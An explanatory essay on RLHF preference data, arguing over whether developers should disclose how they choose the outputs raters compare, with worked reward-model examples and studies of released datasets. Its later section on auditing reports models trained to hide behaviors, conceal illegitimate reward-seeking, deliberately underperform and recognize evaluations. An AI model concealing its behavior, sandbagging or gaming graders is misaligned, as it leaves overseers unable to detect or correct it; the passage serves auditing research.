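# Should developers disclose how they select the outputs human raters compare?

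## How developers choose the outputs that raters compare

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments. A rater (also called an annotator or labeler) reads a prompt and two or more answers, then picks the best one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train a model to produce more answers like the ones raters picked. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. It is now one of several stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, along with imitating written examples and practicing on tasks with checkable answers. It matters most where answers can't be checked, such as in choosing a tone, being tactful, deciding when to refuse, and handling questions on which people disagree.

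Raters choose only among the answers the developer shows them. The developer decides beforehand which prompts to use, which models write the answers and which answers appear side by side. These rules make up the selection protocol. The developer also writes rater instructions, which explain what counts as a better answer. Developers don't publish most of this. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the collection of preference data as among the most opaque parts of the process, and reports that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Should developers have to disclose their selection protocols, and if so, to everyone or only to a regulator or an auditor?

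How developers choose the outputs is a separate question from the more familiar one of who the raters are. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate outputs hardly ever produced the religious reply, raters would compare one secular answer with another, and the data would contain nothing about faith. This would be true even if the developer had recruited believers and unbelievers in exact proportion to the population. Survey researchers have known for decades that the options a poll offers can strongly affect what it seems to show about a population. Zhang and colleagues say that work on preference data has largely overlooked this.

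### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, which gives off dangerous chlorine gas. Several things have to happen before this question can affect a future model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a human-rated dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA in enough detail to serve as a guide to these steps.

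The developer first chooses the prompts. Wang and colleagues took theirs from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, balanced them by topic and complexity or by language, and filtered out potentially unsafe material. A filter like that might remove the bleach question before any rater saw it.

Developers then generate candidate outputs for each prompt. A language model writes by drawing each next word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and had two different ones answer each prompt, which gave one pair per prompt. A developer who generates ten answers to a prompt has 45 possible pairs and needs a rule for choosing among them.

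Developers often buy ratings from specialist vendors and agree on the raters' instructions with them. Lambert describes these instructions as intricate documents that spell out corner cases and priorities. Wang and colleagues told raters to check whether code had enough comments when judging programming answers, and to penalize replies in the wrong language when judging the multilingual set. Three to five raters then rated each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither answer valid. After some discards, 40,476 comparisons remained.

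The developer uses these records to train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of text, to score preferred outputs higher than rejected ones. The introduction to Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes the last step as a loop in which the main model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs. With either method, the raters are no longer involved at this stage, and their view on bleach affects the model only through small changes to its parameters.

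Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, an analysis of seven released datasets, write the chance of any given record turning up in a preference dataset as a product of three factors:

Pr(prompt, outputs, label) = Pr(prompt) × Pr(outputs | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, outputs)

The upright bar means "given". The prompt distribution describes how often a question like the bleach one comes up, the output distribution describes which two answers are paired given that question, and the label distribution describes which answer the rater picks given the question and that pair. The selection protocol sets the prompt and output distributions. Raters supply the label distribution, and their instructions influence it. These roles sometimes overlap. In some projects raters write their own prompts, and a developer who discards pairs after seeing the labels also changes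 the label distribution.

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if the outputs shown together differ in the relevant feature, so that the dataset can reveal it. It is expressed if that feature predicts which output raters chose. A preference must be measurable to be expressed, and because measurability depends only on the outputs, an analyst can assess it before anyone rates them.

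### The choices inside a selection protocol

A large part of designing a protocol is choosing where the outputs come from. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that the best preference data is on-policy, meaning that the outputs come from the model in training or a close relative, since writing style differs between model families. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) say that drawing both answers from the current model is common practice but argue that it is wasteful. They instead shift one answer toward what the model already tends to produce and the other away from it. In one training setup, with a reward model in place of human raters, this cut labeling and computing costs by more than 40%. On-policy data can also narrow the range of values that raters compare, because a model whose outputs consistently reflect one outlook will mostly produce variations on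 it.

Developers can make a model's outputs more random by raising a setting called temperature, but this does not reliably widen the range of values the outputs express. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely words more often, and different words can express the same attitude. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models at three temperatures and found no consistent relation between temperature and the range of values in the answers. The number of outputs also matters, though raters usually see four at most.

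Using several source models adds variety, but the number of models and how the developer combines them also matter. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets in which the same two models write every pair and the larger model's answer always counts as the preferred one. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller in 30%, guessing the preferred answer from bullet points alone succeeds 75% of the time. For any surface feature, the success rate is one half plus half the difference between the two models' rates of using it. This success rate doesn't depend on the quality of the answers, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. For one small model, the original training data, with outputs from many models and an AI judge, raised average benchmark scores by 4.8 points, while versions built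 from fixed pairs left them about the same. Adding source models recovered part of the lost improvement in most of the models tested. Human raters would make surface features less predictive because they can choose the smaller model's answer, but the features would still predict preferences to the extent that one model keeps winning.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes 200,000 prompts, each paired with a chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and a rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. No rater took part. The report lists the prompt sources and filters, so outsiders can at least see what was being contrasted.

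More often, a developer generates a batch of outputs, scores them automatically and pairs them by score. *DCRM* (2025) describes the conventional rule as matching the highest-scoring output with the lowest. The scores typically come from an earlier reward model or an AI judge, and a difference between outputs that doesn't affect their scores won't affect which ones are paired. For example, a religious and a secular reply that are equally well written might get equal scores and never be paired.

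The rule for pairing answers has a large effect, and which rule is best depends on how the pairs are used. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a pool of 30 models answer one set of prompts, used one AI judge for the labels, and varied the rule for picking two answers. They trained a reward model on each resulting dataset from the same starting point, which scored 0.290 on a standard test. The gain over that score ranged from 0.224, under a rule that often pairs two strong answers, to 0.339, under a rule aimed at the widest plausible gap in quality. Random pairing gave 0.278, and the team treats a difference of 0.02 as significant. They also tried always pairing answers from the same large model and small model, without a judge, as in *Olmo 3*. This produced the weakest reward model, with a gain of 0.100, but the best average result when they trained a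 main model on the pairs directly. These tests mostly measure skill, though, and the labels came from a model, so the size of the effect on values learned from people remains unknown.

Finally, developers choose which pairs to discard. Wang and colleagues dropped any pair if even one rater had said that neither answer was valid. They kept the three ratings that agreed most, and removed the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. They published pairs whose ratings averaged to a tie but didn't train the reward model on them. This filtering is sensible quality control, and the remaining ratings agreed closely as a result. But it also removes comparisons on which people strongly disagreed, which a reader interested in values would most want to see.

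### What a missing comparison does

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices. In Lambert's presentation, the chance that a rater prefers one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of i − score of j

If two outputs have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either. The higher-scoring output is chosen 73% of the time if it leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two, and 95% if it leads by three. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

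Here are three invented answers to the earlier question about bleach. Output A is plain and accurate: "No. That releases chlorine gas." Output B is warm and accurate, and thanks the user for checking before giving the same warning. Output C is warm but wrong, and praises the plan and tells the user to go ahead. In this example, raters choose B over A 70% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 79%. They like warmth but care much more about accuracy.

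Suppose an output's score is the sum of two weights, one added if it is warm and one added if it is accurate. A and B differ only in warmth, so the 70% result gives a warmth weight of 0.85. B and C differ only in accuracy, so the 90% result gives an accuracy weight of 2.20. A therefore scores 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 higher than C, which the formula converts to 79%, so the two weights fit all three results.

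Suppose the protocol only pairs A with B. This could happen because both come from a model that rarely gets this question wrong, or because a filter removes wrong answers before raters see them. The warmth weight is still 0.85. But both outputs are accurate, so the accuracy weight cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Any accuracy weight then fits the data equally well, including 0, 2.20 and −5.

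| Output | Warm | Accurate | Score if raters compare all pairs | Score if raters compare only A and B, accuracy weight left at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | 2.20 | 0 |
| B | yes | yes | 3.05 | 0.85 |
| C | yes | no | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With the accuracy weight at zero, the reward model scores the dangerous answer C the same as B and higher than A. It predicts that raters would pick C over A 70% of the time, but they would actually do so only 21% of the time. A million more comparisons of A with B would make the estimate of the warmth weight more precise but leave the accuracy weight at zero.

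Real reward models have billions of adjustable numbers instead of two, and they start from a language model that has already absorbed much about what is true. They also train on many prompts, some of which will pair a right answer with a wrong one. So the accuracy weight would seldom be exactly zero, but something other than the raters would set it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, calls the reward inferred from comparisons "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". *ResponseRank* (2025) states more exactly that scores are meaningfully comparable only between outputs, or features of outputs, linked by similar training comparisons. If raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, there is no evidence for the claim that some poem outscores some program.

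Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, report that chatbots trained for a warmer tone lost up to 30% of their accuracy and went along with users' mistaken beliefs 40% more often. They fine-tuned the models directly rather than training them on raters' comparisons, so the result isn't evidence that badly chosen pairs cause the problem. But it does suggest that optimizing a reward that measures warmth but not accuracy would be risky.

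Rater instructions don't show how the developer chose the outputs. A developer might tell raters to put accuracy before everything else, and the raters might do exactly that. But if outputs A and B are both accurate, the rule can't decide between them. Someone who read the instructions would still conclude that the developer had trained the model to put accuracy first. Movva and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which two datasets had identical rater instructions but could measure quite different preferences because their outputs were generated differently.

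### What a developer could disclose, and to whom

A developer could disclose its selection protocol in perhaps a page or two, listing the source models, temperature, pairing rule, filters, and share of pairs discarded. That would give readers enough to suspect that wrong answers never reached the raters. The developer could also release its instructions, which show what it wanted raters to reward, or the preference data itself. From the data, an analyst could count how often the two outputs in a pair differed in accuracy and which one raters preferred. But the data omits discarded pairs, so the analyst would learn of them only if the protocol mentioned them. The data is also the hardest of the three to release. Lambert notes that vendors' default contract terms often prohibit buyers from publishing what they have bought.

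A developer can disclose information publicly, or confidentially to a customer building a product on the model, an auditor or a regulator, who must then keep it secret. It could also combine these, for example by publishing its protocol, showing the instructions to customers who ask, and letting an auditor search the data on the developer's own machines. An objection to one arrangement, such as that publishing the data would give rivals an expensive asset, may have little force against another, such as giving a regulator a two-page description of the protocol in confidence.

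## How Meta's Community Alignment study changed the answers raters saw

The bleach example uses invented numbers to show how a missing comparison could distort a reward model. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured the effect with real prompts. They compared what people want from chatbots with what models write, then tested how much models could learn from three sets of candidate outputs.

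### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked the best of four short answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers by hand, two that expressed opposite values and one that was balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model.

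The answers in most sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual autonomy, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, equality and having a say in decisions.

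Someone who always picked the secular-rational answer scored 1 on that dimension, and someone who always picked the traditional answer scored 0. Balanced answers counted as 0.5. Scores spread widely around the middle in all five countries. The countries differed little from one another, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same country.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and had GPT-4o judge the values in their answers. In English, nearly every model favored secular-rational over traditional values and self-expression over survival values. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

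The other 59% of people didn't necessarily dislike what models write, because the calculation leaves out every occasion on which someone picked the default Llama answer. Americans picked it most often (61% of the time) and Indians least often (35%). Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the hand-picked answers, so those values appeared in two of the four answers. But the default's popularity also suggests that people often chose answers for reasons other than values, such as clarity. When the researchers put the default answers back in, scores shifted toward self-expression, though a significant share of people in every country stayed on the survival side.

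### Asking one model for four different answers

At a temperature of one, a set of four independently generated answers contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across the models.

If a model wrote traditional answers at the same rate for every prompt, a 15% chance of finding one in a set would mean about a 4% chance for each answer. A developer would then have to draw about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. The rate surely varies from prompt to prompt, so the developer would need even more.

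Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," without specifying which values. Sets now contained a traditional answer 60% of the time and a survival answer 53% of the time. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", the answers GPT-4o wrote independently were near-copies that agreed to chat and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote the answers together, one treated procrastination as a sign that the user might need a break or some company, and another offered to talk through the task.

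### What models learned from each set of answers

The training experiment used prompts from PRISM, an earlier public dataset in which 1,500 raters talked to chatbots, often about their values. PRISM's designers tried to get variety by drawing answers to each conversation's opening prompt independently from 21 models (an older group than the 21 in the survey). After that, raters compared answers from the one model they had preferred in the first round. Zhang and colleagues used only the opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing.

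The researchers made three datasets from these prompts. The first had answers that one Llama model wrote independently, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had answers that the same Llama model wrote together. GPT-4o, rather than a person, labeled all three datasets by picking the answer that best expressed a target value, and the researchers repeated this for each of the four values.

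They then tried to teach two Llama models each value in four ways. The simplest was to put ten examples of preferred answers in the model's prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, and DPO trained it on preferred and rejected answers in pairs. In the last method, GRPO, the model wrote several new answers to each prompt and the judge's scores determined which ones training reinforced. Finally, the judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for the smaller model with DPO:

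| Value the judge preferred | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Answers written together gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases, which covered two models, four methods and four values. The researchers summarize the fine-tuning results as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%, which is about right for most of them. Secular-rational values were harder to teach, with win rates between 54% and 70%. Putting examples in the prompt barely worked for survival values. The one exception came from that group, where the smaller model scored 43% with answers written together and 49% with PRISM's originals.

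One model beat 21 because the 21 models mostly express the same values by default, so drawing from more of them mainly adds variety in wording. Using more models did help a little with traditional and survival values, as the table shows. The single Llama model could write traditional answers but rarely did so unless asked. When it writes four answers in one go, it can also take the first three into account in the fourth. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing the answers together and how much came from asking for diverse values.

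The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labeled by hand, it was 85.8% accurate on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems to, because they were testing whether a model could learn the judge's preferences from each dataset, whatever those preferences were. That seems right, but it means the experiment doesn't show whether people would like the resulting models. The GRPO results are also harder to compare, which makes them weaker evidence than the DPO and fine-tuning results. Several GRPO models trained on independent answers collapsed into refusing requests or just saying "no", and the researchers had to keep them closer to the original model, which may have lowered their win rates.

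The two value dimensions are broad, so if a model can't learn even these from independently sampled answers, it probably can't learn subtler values from them either. The success of negatively correlated sampling is harder to generalize from, as the researchers acknowledge, because they tested it only on these two dimensions. Beyond them, they can offer only examples of answer sets that differ in other ways.

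They then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. For the first prompt in a conversation, raters saw three answers that a Llama model had generated together, plus its default answer. For later prompts, the model generated all four together. The instructions told raters to go by their own opinions, not by what they thought the company might value. Meta published the sampling prompts and rater instructions with the dataset, one of the seven that Movva and colleagues analyzed.

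### When raters disagree

The choice of outputs also matters when raters see every kind of answer but disagree about which is best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, a standard reward model ranks outputs in the same way as Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of outputs comes up equally often.

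Take the user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and three invented replies. X is secular, Y mentions faith briefly, and Z is a long prayer. Suppose 55% of raters rank them X, Y, Z, and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X. If raters only compare X with Y, then X wins with 55% of the vote. Now add Z and compare all the pairs equally often:

| Reply | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
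|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Y | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Z | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Y now has the highest average, so it gets the highest reward, even though no rater has changed their mind about X and Y. The cause is that a reward model gives each reply a single score. Y has to score far above Z because everyone prefers Y to Z, but X has to score only just above Z because it beats Z narrowly. Together these comparisons push Y above X, and raters' preference for X over Y is too slight to prevent it. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put Y 0.53 points ahead, which means the reward model predicts that 63% of raters would choose Y over X, when only 45% would.

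Y might well be the better reply to train on, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of raters rank X last. People who study voting have argued about such cases for centuries. Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as X does here. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known property of the method. But in this example the developer determines which reply wins by deciding whether to include Z.

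The top-scoring answer also depends on how often Z appears. Suppose a developer draws both replies in each pair independently, and X and Y are equally common. By the same equations, X scores highest as long as Z makes up less than 10% of the replies, and Y scores highest above that. X would therefore win if the model seldom writes long prayers, but prompting the same model for diverse values might make Y win. Negatively correlated sampling lets researchers detect more preferences, but it can also change which answer wins when those preferences conflict.

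### Sampling rates and near-duplicates

Recent theory shows that these effects aren't limited to one example. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that under IPO, a training method related to DPO, a developer can move the best answer from first place to any position except last, for some sets of preferences, just by changing how often each answer is sampled. The proof assumes the raters' true choice probabilities are known, so collecting more labels wouldn't fix the problem. Sampling doesn't change the ranking if a single Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices, which roughly means that they agree apart from random noise. Even then, sampling popular answers more often can make the trained model concentrate on them more heavily.

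Developers who train in several rounds often take each round's candidate outputs from the latest model, which can compound the effect. Chen and colleagues simulated such rounds using preferences built from an older NVIDIA dataset. When the simulations relied heavily on the latest model's outputs and made large updates, the models ended up giving the top answer almost every time. Where the preferences formed a loop, like rock-paper-scissors, the models could cycle between answers without settling on one.

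Uneven pairing can also lead a model to favor a worse answer when raters agree. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Its toy model has only one adjustable number, and raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, the first usually wins, and training raises the number. The model then favors the first answer over the second, even though raters like the second best. If each pair were compared equally often, the model would favor the second. Real models have far more than one adjustable number, but they still can't represent every pattern of preferences, so the trained model can depend on how often each pair came up.

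Near-duplicate answers can also make the mix of outputs lopsided. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can noticeably change the rewards that standard methods learn, even though the developer learns almost nothing new from it about what raters want. They illustrated this with descriptions of Paris that emphasized food, art or romance, and used a language model to play three types of rater. Descriptions about romance got the highest average reward on the original dataset, but those about art ranked first after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions.

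Their remedy is to weight each answer by how different it is from the rest, so that near-copies share the weight of one answer. This kept the rewards for the three topics about the same with and without the copies. Procaccia and colleagues caution that they built the Paris case to show the problem and don't know how common near-copies are in practice. The Meta study suggests that they may be quite common, at least if answers with the same values count as near-copies, since most sets of four independent answers contained no traditional or survival answers.

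*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives a reason for caution about always using negatively correlated sampling. It compares the average satisfaction that users could have had with the average that training actually delivers. Standard RLHF can fall far short when the developer draws the two outputs in a pair independently, and there is no limit to how far short it can fall when the draws are correlated. Negatively correlated sampling is one way of correlating the outputs, though the proof concerns the worst possible case and is little guide to typical ones. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up, also co-written by Haghtalab, with the more optimistic subtitle "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner". Gölz and colleagues also found that a different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps the shortfall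 within a fixed limit however the developer samples the pairs.

### What the protocol adds to the labels

In the three-reply example, 55% of raters choose X over Y whether or not Z is in the dataset. Someone who saw only that result would expect the trained model to give X, the secular reply. They could predict Y only if they knew that raters also saw Z, and roughly how often. A selection protocol would show where the replies came from and how the developer paired them.

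Knowing the protocol also helps readers interpret the labels. In the Meta survey, Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time. A reader who knew how the researchers had put the sets together would be more cautious about taking this as strong support for the default's values, because the default usually shared its values with one of the other three answers and the researchers had prompted for it differently.

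Disclosure matters most when a preference seems absent. If the labels show no sign that raters favor traditional answers, the raters may not favor them or may rarely have seen one. If the protocol disclosed that the developer drew every answer independently from models with similar defaults, readers would know to treat the question as open.

But a description of the protocol can also mislead. In the Meta experiment, a dataset with answers from 21 models did not teach a wider range of values than one with answers from a single model, though most people would expect it to. A developer could prevent this mistake by also reporting how often raters' options included each type of answer, as Zhang and colleagues did with their figures of 15% and 60%. A developer can calculate such figures before hiring any raters, but has to decide which values to count.

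## What analysts found in seven released preference datasets

Outsiders with access to preference data could look for gaps like the one in the bleach example, but the datasets are far too big to read. Movva and colleagues built a method that automates much of the reading and applied it to seven public datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment. A third comes from Chatbot Arena (Arena for short), a website where visitors pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. The fourth, HH-RLHF, is an early Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the fifth uses Reddit upvotes as ratings of people's comments. The last two, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture, play a small part in the analysis.

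### Turning pairs of answers into a list of preferences

The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a numerical record of how the two differ. People can't interpret this record, so a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks it into parts. The network learns to rebuild every difference in the dataset from a set of 32 features, using about four for a typical pair. Because so few are available, each feature tends to capture one recurring contrast, such as one answer using emojis and the other not.

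A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the two answers differ. To check the description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer in each fits it better. Movva and colleagues dropped any feature whose values didn't match these judgments, which left about 20 of the 32 features in an average dataset.

None of these steps uses the raters' choices, so the remaining features are the dataset's measurable preferences. To find the expressed preferences, the method fits a regression for each feature:

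Pr(first output chosen) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)

Here σ is the function the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a gap in scores into a probability. The number b measures how well the feature predicts raters' choices once length is accounted for. Raters often favor longer answers, so without the length term any feature common in long answers would look popular.

Movva and colleagues report the results as changes in win rate. A change of −31 points for refusals means that an answer wins roughly 34% of the time when only it refuses, compared with roughly 65% when only its rival does.

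They also compared the features with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, using AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters in Community Alignment had written down their reasons. About 60% of these reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

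The method relies on embeddings, which are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so the researchers removed questions with objectively right answers, such as math and coding problems. A developer therefore couldn't use the method to show that its raters put accuracy first.

### What each dataset could measure

Raters for both PRISM and Community Alignment were told to start "values-guided" conversations. The answers they saw in PRISM varied mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all, for example by giving real information about abortion or declining to. In Community Alignment, the answers varied more in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations, practical steps versus advice about mindset, and optimism versus criticism. Movva and colleagues think this is probably because PRISM's answers were sampled independently, while Community Alignment's were generated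 with a request for diverse values.

The datasets also differed in their raters, prompts and models, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But the explanation fits the Meta training experiment, where how the answers were generated had large effects even though the prompts stayed the same.

A list of features can't include a contrast that never occurs in the data, such as one between religious and secular answers, so readers have to notice the gap themselves. A contrast may also be missing because it is too rare to be among the 32 features listed. An analyst who suspects a particular gap can search the pairs of outputs for it directly.

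### What raters preferred

These are some of the larger effects:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
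| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes practical steps over mindset | +17 points | 15% |

The Arena result on refusals is the most worrying. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content, and raters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. HH-RLHF raters, by contrast, preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. Developers commonly mix several datasets, so they may be training a model on contradictory preferences without knowing it.

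Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these Arena pairs, out of about 240,000 comparisons in the two releases before filtering, and trained a small reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original data had favored unsafe answers. Its other scores barely changed. 46.2% is still a poor score, and the test doesn't measure how much safer a chatbot trained with this reward model would be.

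The 34-point drop for sustainability probably reflects raters' rejection of irrelevant answers, though a reader could easily mistake it for hostility to environmental advice. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts, and 75% of the raters described themselves as center or left-leaning. The sampling instructions may have contributed, since a model asked for four answers with diverse values might well include an eco-friendly one whether or not the question calls for it. A reward model trained on these choices could then mark down sustainability even where it is relevant.

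Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. A model can still learn the correlation, so the list of features is more useful for predicting what training might reward than for explaining what raters wanted. Averages also hide disagreement among raters. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a 48-point lower win rate, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

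*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method with some of the same limits. The researchers had a language model read each pair and the rater's choice, then propose principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar principles, kept one from each group, and tested how well a model applying it reproduced the raters' choices. The best principles formed a short "constitution" for the dataset. When the principle applied, picking the answer that emphasized neutrality over information matched raters' choices 58% of the time in PRISM but only 41% in Arena. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions can fit the same data equally well, and that a short list of principles inevitably simplifies the data.

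Movva and colleagues compared their method with the older Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Their method produced 43 statistically significant predictors of raters' choices out of 50, and Inverse Constitutional AI produced 28. The older method missed the Arena raters' preference for unsafe answers and the apparent dislike of sustainability, and it doesn't cover measurable preferences. But each method found some predictors the other missed, so an auditor might want to use both.

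### Is it enough to test the finished model?

A developer might argue that people can test the finished model instead of examining its preference data, and for many purposes that is right. To learn whether a chatbot flatters users or leans secular, they can ask it thousands of questions and count how often it does. The Meta researchers measured the values of 21 models this way without needing to know how the developers had trained them. Tests also measure the combined effects of every stage of training, while preference data covers only one.

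Tests are less reliable when a behavior appears only in particular circumstances. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and taught them not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times, with ten guesses each time. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, but the average across tools was only 22.2% on the hardest group of models.

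The agent reliably caught flattery, which appears in ordinary conversation. It did worse with a model that gave in to users even when they were wrong, identifying this behavior in 17 of 64 attempts. Badly chosen comparisons could plausibly produce this behavior. In one set of models, the agent noticed skepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts, because the skepticism appeared only when specific legislation came up.

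These percentages are a rough guide at best. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model would probably find more. Ordinary preference training also doesn't deliberately teach a model to hide its behavior, which may make the behavior easier to find. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviors implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely, and values learned from thousands of varied comparisons seem more like the latter.

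In a 2025 experiment led by Samuel Marks, who also worked on AuditBench, four teams of people examined a model trained to conceal that it was pursuing high reward scores by illegitimate means. Three of the teams found the hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which auditors who could see only a model's outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

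Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports some signs that the model recognized evaluations and reasoned about how graders would score its answers, though this seemed to affect its behavior only modestly. The company's alignment assessment included a review of training data as well as behavioral tests.

However, it can be hard to tell from reading training data how it will change a model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest. They built thousands of datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in unrelated areas, and asked machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of them. The researchers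 were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. These datasets contained example answers to imitate, so the figures may not carry over to preference data, but they suggest that people who use AI to analyze released data will learn much more from it than people who just read it.

### Reading values from a reward model

An auditor could also examine the reward model directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and Kirk (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a word or part of one) to questions about values. They found large differences between models trained for similar purposes.

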